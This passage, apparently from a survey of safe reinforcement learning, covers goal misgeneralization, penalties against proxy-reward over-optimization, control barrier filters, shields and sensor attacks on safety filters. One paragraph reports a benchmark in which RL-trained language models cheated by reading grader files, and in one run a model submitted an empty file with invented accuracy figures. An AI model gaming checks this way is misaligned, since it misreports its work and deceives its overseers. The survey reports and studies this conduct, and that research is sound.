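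This is a large improvement for a single human choice. Armstrong and colleagues present the CoinRun problem as solved, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and they don't report how many levels an ideal player could have completed. They tested only one game, with two obvious candidate rewards. On a harder task, the program might not propose the right reward.

### Varying the training levels

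The more direct fix is to move the coin during training. When Langosco and colleagues put it in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, misgeneralization fell sharply. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find them anywhere.

Other games need more variety in their training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary domain randomization, the mouse kept running to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training levels. A version of the keys-and-chests game also needed about 10%. In a third game, which separated the cheese from the dish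 it was usually on, about 1% was enough.

Rare exceptions barely affect the average return, as with ANYmal's rare falls. If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels, a mouse that always runs there earns at least 99% of the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore selected training levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level θ and the policy's own:

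$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

If finding the cheese is worth 1 point, the corner-running mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 when it is elsewhere. A program that keeps choosing high-regret levels will show the mouse more and more levels with the cheese outside the corner. The researchers proved that a policy which nearly minimizes the worst possible regret can't misgeneralize on any mixture of the available levels. In practice, mice trained with each of their regret-based methods reliably found the cheese when it was outside the corner in only 1% of the original levels.

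Measuring regret is difficult because the designer has to know the best possible return. For small mazes, a program can calculate it exactly. With exact values, the most flexible method resisted misgeneralization in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception. Without exact values, the method used the best return the agent had ever achieved on a level. In the keys-and-chests game, the agent rarely achieved a good return by luck on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the agent's regret on those levels, chose the wrong ones for training, and did worse than plain domain randomization.

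Level selection can't teach the agent the difference between the two goals if no training level separates them and the program can't create one by editing. The reward must also be correct on the unusual levels, which a designer is least likely to have thought about.

Without such levels, it is hard to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, preferring colour to shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in 108 agents trained to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most of these agents were trained on one target and then on another, and they still preferred features of the first target after the second round. Retraining an agent on the right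 goal may therefore leave part of the old one in place.

### Limiting the optimization

A designer who can't perfect the reward can still stop the agent from pursuing it too far. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy with acceptable behaviour, such as a model of ordinary human driving. Average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes as long as people drive normally, since hardly anyone parks on a ramp for ever. The stand-in breaks down in situations the base policy almost never reaches. Their method therefore trains the agent to maximize

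$$J(\pi,\tilde{R}) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^{2}\big(\mu_{\pi}\,\Vert\,\mu_{\text{base}}\big)}$$

Here J is the return on the stated reward R̃, and μ is the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The χ² term measures how much these shares differ between the new policy and the base policy, and λ weights the penalty. Suppose cars under the base policy stand still on the ramp 1% of the time. The penalty is about 0.1λ for a policy that raises this to 2%, and 4.9λ for one that raises it to 50%.

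A simpler and more common limit compares only the action probabilities in each state. But small changes in action can add up. If a policy gives a patient slightly less insulin than the base policy at every dose, its actions stay close to the base policy's while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both limits on tasks from Pan and colleagues. They changed the insulin task so that the intended reward was patient health and the stated reward prioritized cost. The results are median intended rewards over five training runs, and higher (less negative) is better.

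| Task | Base policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on states and actions | Trained on the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without a limit, the agents did far worse than the policies they were supposed to improve on. Limiting actions prevented these failures, but in two of the tasks the agent did no better than the base policy. Limiting both states and actions improved on the base policy in all three. The same approach helped with a language model trained on a learned reward. Its outputs were scored with a larger reward model, used as a proxy for human opinion. Training without a limit lowered the score from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a χ² limit raised it to 16.94.

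These figures show each limit at its best, because the researchers tried several values of λ and reported the one with the highest intended reward. A designer who could measure the intended reward well enough to choose λ this way would have little need for a substitute. The theory suggests a value for λ, but that value depends on how closely the two rewards agree under the base policy, which the designer would have to estimate.

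The limit restricts helpful departures from the base policy as well as harmful ones. In the pandemic task, the limited agent recovered only a small part of the possible improvement, presumably because the best policy behaves very differently from the base policy. The method also requires a base policy that is already acceptable, which a new kind of robot may not have. If designers can specify which outcomes to avoid, they can impose explicit safety constraints instead, but these can be incomplete, just as a reward can.

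### Language models trained by reinforcement

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write code and operate other software, often with a reward for passing automatic tests. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 such models multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut, such as reading the grader's files. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model but trained afterwards mainly on examples, did so in 0.6%. In one run, R1-Zero detected that the checker never opened the required model file, so it submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Because all of the two models' training after the base model differed, reinforcement learning may not explain the entire gap. Closing off the shortcuts reduced cheating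 by 87.7% without reducing the number of tasks solved, but models that had almost never cheated did so more often on harder versions of the tasks. Rogero found that studies disagree on whether more capable language models cheat more often.

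## A humanoid trained with a safety filter

A designer who can't write a perfect reward may still be able to state what must never happen, such as a robot hitting a wall. But an agent that learns by trying actions will try dangerous ones too, and it learns that they are dangerous only from the results. A car that explored by steering at random would almost certainly crash before it learned to drive. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, point out that most algorithms guarantee a good policy only in the long run, and that earlier policies may break the machine.

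Training in simulation avoids the damage, but Google Research's *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (2022) notes that engineers may instead train or fine-tune a policy on the real robot, which brings back the risk of damage.

### A limit on average harm

The constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal to the ordinary MDP. Besides the reward, each step has a cost c, for example 1 if the robot touches something and 0 otherwise. The agent must then solve

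$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le C_{\max}$$

A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. The designer then doesn't have to guess how large the penalty for a collision should be, and a wrong guess is one way a reward can go wrong.

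However, the limit applies to an average. Suppose C_max is 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ = 1. A robot that brushes a wall for one step in every tenth episode meets the limit, and so does one that touches nothing for 999 episodes and then presses against a person for 100 steps in the next. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the guarantees of constrained policy optimization, a well-known algorithm for such problems, hold only in expectation.

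Setting the limit to zero would rule out both robots in theory, but the program has to estimate the average from a finite number of episodes. An accident that happens once in 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of not occurring in a sample of 1,000. The agent also has to cause some harm before it can learn how severe that harm is.

### A limit on every action

A control barrier function restricts each action instead of the average. The designer writes a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Every action must then satisfy

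$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge of the safe region, the more slowly it may approach. If h starts at 2 and α is 1 per second, h can fall no faster than 2e^(−t), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays there.

Take a robot that must stay at least 0.5 m from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes

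$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.5)$$

With α = 1, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 2.5 m away, at 0.5 m/s from 1 m and at 0.1 m/s from 0.6 m. At 0.5 m it must stop.

A safety filter applies this rule to a learned policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the filter as a projection that finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy proposes approaching the wall at 1.5 m/s from 1 m away, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves movement along the wall unchanged.

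The rule depends on an accurate model of the robot's motion. The wall example assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. With α = 2, the robot may approach at 4 m/s from 2.5 m away, but it must then brake at 8 m/s² to keep obeying the rule. A robot that can't brake that hard will violate the rule, so the designer must choose a smaller α or include the speed in h.

The rule also relies on the measured distance. Suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 0.2 m. The filter then allows

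$$v \le \alpha\,(d + 0.2 - 0.5) = \alpha\,(d - 0.3)$$

When the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, the filter reads 0.7 m and, with α = 1, still allows it to approach at 0.2 m/s. The robot can get within 0.3 m of the wall without the filter detecting a violation, because its reading never falls below 0.5 m. The proof still holds, but for the measured distance rather than the true one. The filter is therefore vulnerable to small sensor errors, like those that toppled ANYmal.

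A designer who knows the largest possible error can add it to the required distance. The robot then stays 0.7 m away according to its sensors and at least 0.5 m away in reality. However, it can't enter a corridor narrower than 1.4 m, even when its sensors are accurate.

### Filtering actions during training

Filters can also interfere with a policy's task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, warn that a filtered system may go round in circles or get stuck. For example, if a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar, the policy may keep proposing to walk straight ahead. The filter removes the forward speed but adds no sideways speed, so the robot stops in front of the pillar.

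Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the filter during training so that the policy learns to behave safely without it. At each step, the policy proposes a velocity v. The program then carries out

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{\max(0,\; b - a \cdot v)}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\, a, \qquad a = \nabla h,\quad b = -\alpha h$$

The vector a points in the direction in which h rises fastest, which in the wall example is straight away from the wall. At 1 m from the wall with α = 1, b is −0.5. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s towards the wall, a · v is −1.5, which is 1.0 below b. The filter adds 1.0 m/s away from the wall, which leaves 0.5 m/s towards it. With this formula, the program doesn't have to solve an optimization problem at every step in each of 4,096 simultaneous simulations.

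A filter alone would hide the policy's mistakes from it, so Yang and colleagues also changed the reward. One term is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

This is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. With σ = 0.5, a correction of 0.1 m/s loses 0.04 and a correction of 0.5 m/s loses 0.63. A second term is meant to penalize actions that break the barrier condition. (The published formula instead rewards actions for satisfying the condition with room to spare, probably because it has "max" where the description calls for "min".)

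*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives separate evidence for penalizing corrections. When the filter turns several different proposals into the same action, the agent can't learn which proposal was better. This stalled 4 of 10 training runs until the researchers added a penalty for corrections.

### What the proof covers

The barrier condition describes continuous motion, but a simulator moves in steps. Yang and colleagues proved that the filter still works if the steps are short:

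$$h(q_k) \ge (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h(q_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t}$$

Here q_k is the position after k steps of length Δt, and μ bounds the error from treating h as linear within a step. For a flat wall, h is linear, so μ is zero. With α = 1 and steps of 0.005 seconds, h can then shrink by at most 0.5% per step. For curved obstacles, the last term lets h dip slightly below zero, but this term approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

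The theorem assumes that a point moves exactly as commanded and that the filter corrects every step. A humanoid sways and slips, and Yang and colleagues removed the filter after training, so the proof doesn't cover the policy that runs on the robot. The theorem also assumes that h is smooth, but in their navigation experiment h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, and its gradient changes abruptly halfway between two obstacles.

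### Removing the filter

Yang and colleagues measured what each part contributes by training a simulated point to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table shows how often each version succeeded in 1,000 new environments. The last column gives the results when the experiment was repeated with random disturbances to the point's velocity.

| Used in training | Filter running in the test | Success | Success with disturbances |
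|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | Yes | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter and safety reward | No | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Safety reward only | No | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter only | Yes | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Filter only | No | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Neither | No | 51.4% | 55.0% |

A policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy trained without any protection, presumably because it had never experienced a collision and nothing else had taught it to avoid obstacles.

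The safety reward accounts for most of the safe behavior the policy retained without the filter. In tests without disturbances, training with both the filter and the reward raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 percentage points over training with the reward alone, which is within the range of chance for 1,000 tests. With disturbances, the gain was 4.1 points, which is less likely to be due to chance. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which matters when training on a real machine.

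Removing the filter from the full method raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. It also removed the only component that checks the policy's actions, so an attacker who misleads the network would face no other safeguard. Yang and colleagues tested random disturbances, but they didn't train an attacker against the unfiltered policy.

They cite limited computing power and noisy estimates of the robot's state as reasons for removing the filter from a humanoid. Limited computing power is a weak reason to remove a filter this simple. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) measured 0.26 milliseconds per step for a standard barrier filter on a desktop computer, while the humanoid's policy has 20 milliseconds per step. Noise is a better reason, because a filter given the wrong position can make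 harmful corrections.

### The G1 among obstacles and on stairs

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, the humanoid used in *Keep on Going*. The network set the target positions of 12 leg joints 50 times a second. They trained it in simulation and transferred it to the real robot without further training.

For obstacles, h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both modeled as cylinders. A depth camera located the obstacles. When an operator commanded the robot to walk into one, the robot changed speed and direction on its own and went around it, with no filter running.

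For stairs, the researchers applied the barrier to the swinging foot. They defined h as the horizontal distance between the foot and the front of the next stair, so that the robot learned not to catch its toe. During training, the critic, but not the policy, received a map of the ground's height. On the real stairs, the robot relied only on sensor readings of its own joints and movement.

This gives a stronger reason to train safety into the policy. A filter needs the value of h, and the G1 had no sensor that measured the distance to the next stair. A filter for the foot could run in the simulator, where the positions of the stairs are available, but not on this robot.

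The G1 climbed wooden stairs 14 cm high and, in a separate test, stairs 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the barrier, the robot caught its foot on the 30 cm stairs and stumbled. The G1 also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors. These runs show that the method can work on hardware, but the researchers give no success rates for it. The new stair policy's reward also included a target foot height based on the next stair and a penalty on foot forces, so the barrier may not be the only reason the robot climbed better.

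### Proving that a system will recover

Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety as the ability to return to a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. They use a Lyapunov function L, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If f(x, π(x)) is the next state under policy π, the condition is

$$L\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) < L(x)$$

The system then moves like a ball rolling down into a bowl. If the condition holds everywhere below a certain height, a system that starts below that height stays there and eventually reaches the bottom. The part of the bowl below that height is a region of attraction.

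The learner doesn't know f exactly. It begins with a rough physical model and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a range of uncertainty, to learn the errors. An action counts as safe only if L would decrease even at the worst end of that range. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. It improves the policy and calculates the largest region where the condition holds.
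2. It finds the state and action in that region about which it is least certain, among those that can't lead out of the region.
3. It tries that action and records the result.
4. It updates the model, which narrows the uncertainty and usually enlarges the region.

In a simulated test, the rough model gave the pendulum too little mass and no friction. The motor was too weak to recover from large angles, so a careless experiment would have made the pendulum fall. The algorithm trained a small neural network and enlarged the safe region over 50 measurements without a fall.

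This is much stronger than a limit on average cost, but it requires a reasonable model, reliable uncertainty ranges and a first policy that is already safe near the target. The experiment also used narrower ranges than the full theorem requires, so its probability guarantee applied to each state separately, not to all states together.

The main obstacle is the size of the grid on which the algorithm checks the condition. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum's angle and speed give 10,000 grid points. Twelve leg joints, each with an angle and a speed, would give 10^48 grid points. *Safe Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov Functions* (2024) describes later methods that train a neural network to represent L, but finding a suitable function for an unknown system remains difficult.

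### Shields and backup controllers

Some safety rules are awkward to express as a distance because they concern sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. A program combines these rules with a simplified model of the environment to construct a shield that prevents the agent from breaking them.

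For example, a delivery robot must never run out of power away from its charger. Suppose it is six steps from the charger and has enough power for six steps. Another step away would leave it seven steps from the charger with power for five, so the shield blocks that move, even though the battery wouldn't run out immediately.

The shield works without any information about the agent's network. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. But someone has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe and when. Building one is manageable for a battery and a map, but much harder for a foot's contact with gravel.

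A backup controller needs a less detailed model. The learned policy acts freely until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple, trusted controller takes over, as in InnoCube's Safety Cage. The designer has to know which states the backup can still recover from. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop, so a monitor that hands over to the brakes 30 m from an obstacle acts too late.

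A suitable backup may not exist either, for example when a robot is in mid-stride. Berkenkamp and colleagues criticize earlier methods for assuming a backup policy without explaining how to find one. Their algorithm uses its current policy as the backup, and that policy takes over whenever exploration reaches the edge of the region proven safe.

### When the filter's model is wrong

All these methods depend on a model, and training can make a good model unreliable by changing what the agent does. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* examines filters that learn their model from data and add a margin for its errors. A margin calibrated on one policy's data covered the errors in as few as 3% of cases when other policies controlled the system. The original policy's movements hadn't varied enough to show how the system responds. Collecting data with deliberately varied movements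 raised coverage to 88–96% on quadrotor tasks.

On walking tasks, policies with the same filter still exceeded the speed limit on up to 2.4% of steps, and a margin large enough for a certificate eliminated most of the return. Combining the filter with constrained methods can help. Of 120 policies trained with penalties or a Lagrange multiplier (the λ of the constrained MDP), the researchers could certify 114 with the filter and 78 without it.

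### Filters under false sensor readings

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) tested the problem from the wall example on a real drone. The drone had to stay inside a square six metres wide while an attacker falsified one of its position readings. With an ordinary barrier filter, the drone left the square when the attacker froze the reading, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 m. Random noise did not make the drone leave the square.

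Their secure filter considers each combination of sensors that could be accurate, without assuming that any particular sensor is. It works out which positions would fit each combination's recent readings and permits only commands that are safe for all of those positions. If no such command exists, it makes the drone stop moving. With this filter, the drone returned to the square and continued its route while the attack was still under way.

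The guarantee assumes that false readings stay within a limit, which was one of eight in this experiment, and that a safe command always exists. The second set of readings was a software copy of the first, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with two real sensors that disagree slightly.

An attacker can also target a neural network that estimates position from camera images. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates the range of estimates that a perturbation within the budget could produce, much as RADIAL calculates ranges of Q-values. If the proposed action might be unsafe for any state in that range, the filter replaces it with the action that has the best worst-case outcome. In simulation, the filter kept a taxiing aircraft on the runway under a PGD attack that otherwise steered it off. The method precomputes its answers on a grid of states, so it has the same problem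 with size as the Lyapunov method, and its proof covers only systems with a single control, such as a rudder.

Requiring an action to be safe for every possible position can leave a robot with no acceptable way round an obstacle. If the robot might be slightly left or right of the centre line, neither turn is safe for both positions. A fixed margin avoids this problem but may be too small when the position error grows. In their paper on obstacle avoidance, Rober and colleagues therefore use the worst case for the part of h's change that the robot can't control, and the estimated position for the part it can. They then train a network to supply a smaller margin where the full one is unnecessary.

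In 1,000 simulated quadrotor flights at one error level, a standard filter allowed violations in 17.7% of flights and the learned filter allowed none. The researchers also tested both filters on a Unitree Go2 robot dog that underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18%, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The standard filter avoided collisions in 7 of 10 runs and the learned one in all 10. That difference could be due to chance, but the collisions matched the known errors, and the learned filter also did better in simulation. The learned margin has no formal guarantee, and the researchers gave the filter limits on how large the errors could be.

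It may be better to correct what the policy observes than to correct its actions. Zongo and Wei (2026) compared the two approaches in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, using simulated delivery drones whose satellite navigation an attacker had distorted. Each drone could slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Both methods first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation that fitted the readings. One then used a barrier function to override unsafe actions, while the other gave the policy that situation as its observation and used the action it selected.

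Correcting the observations cut near-collisions from an average of 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, while overriding the actions made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, whereas the barrier function looked only one second ahead. The barrier function was also simple and hand-written, and with only three possible actions it had little room for fine corrections.

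When the navigation was accurate, correcting the observations raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. This method also provides no separate guarantee, because it relies entirely on the policy to respond well to the situation it is shown. Zongo and Wei suggest that an aviation regulator who requires a formal proof might still prefer to filter the actions, even though this prevented hardly any near-collisions in their tests.
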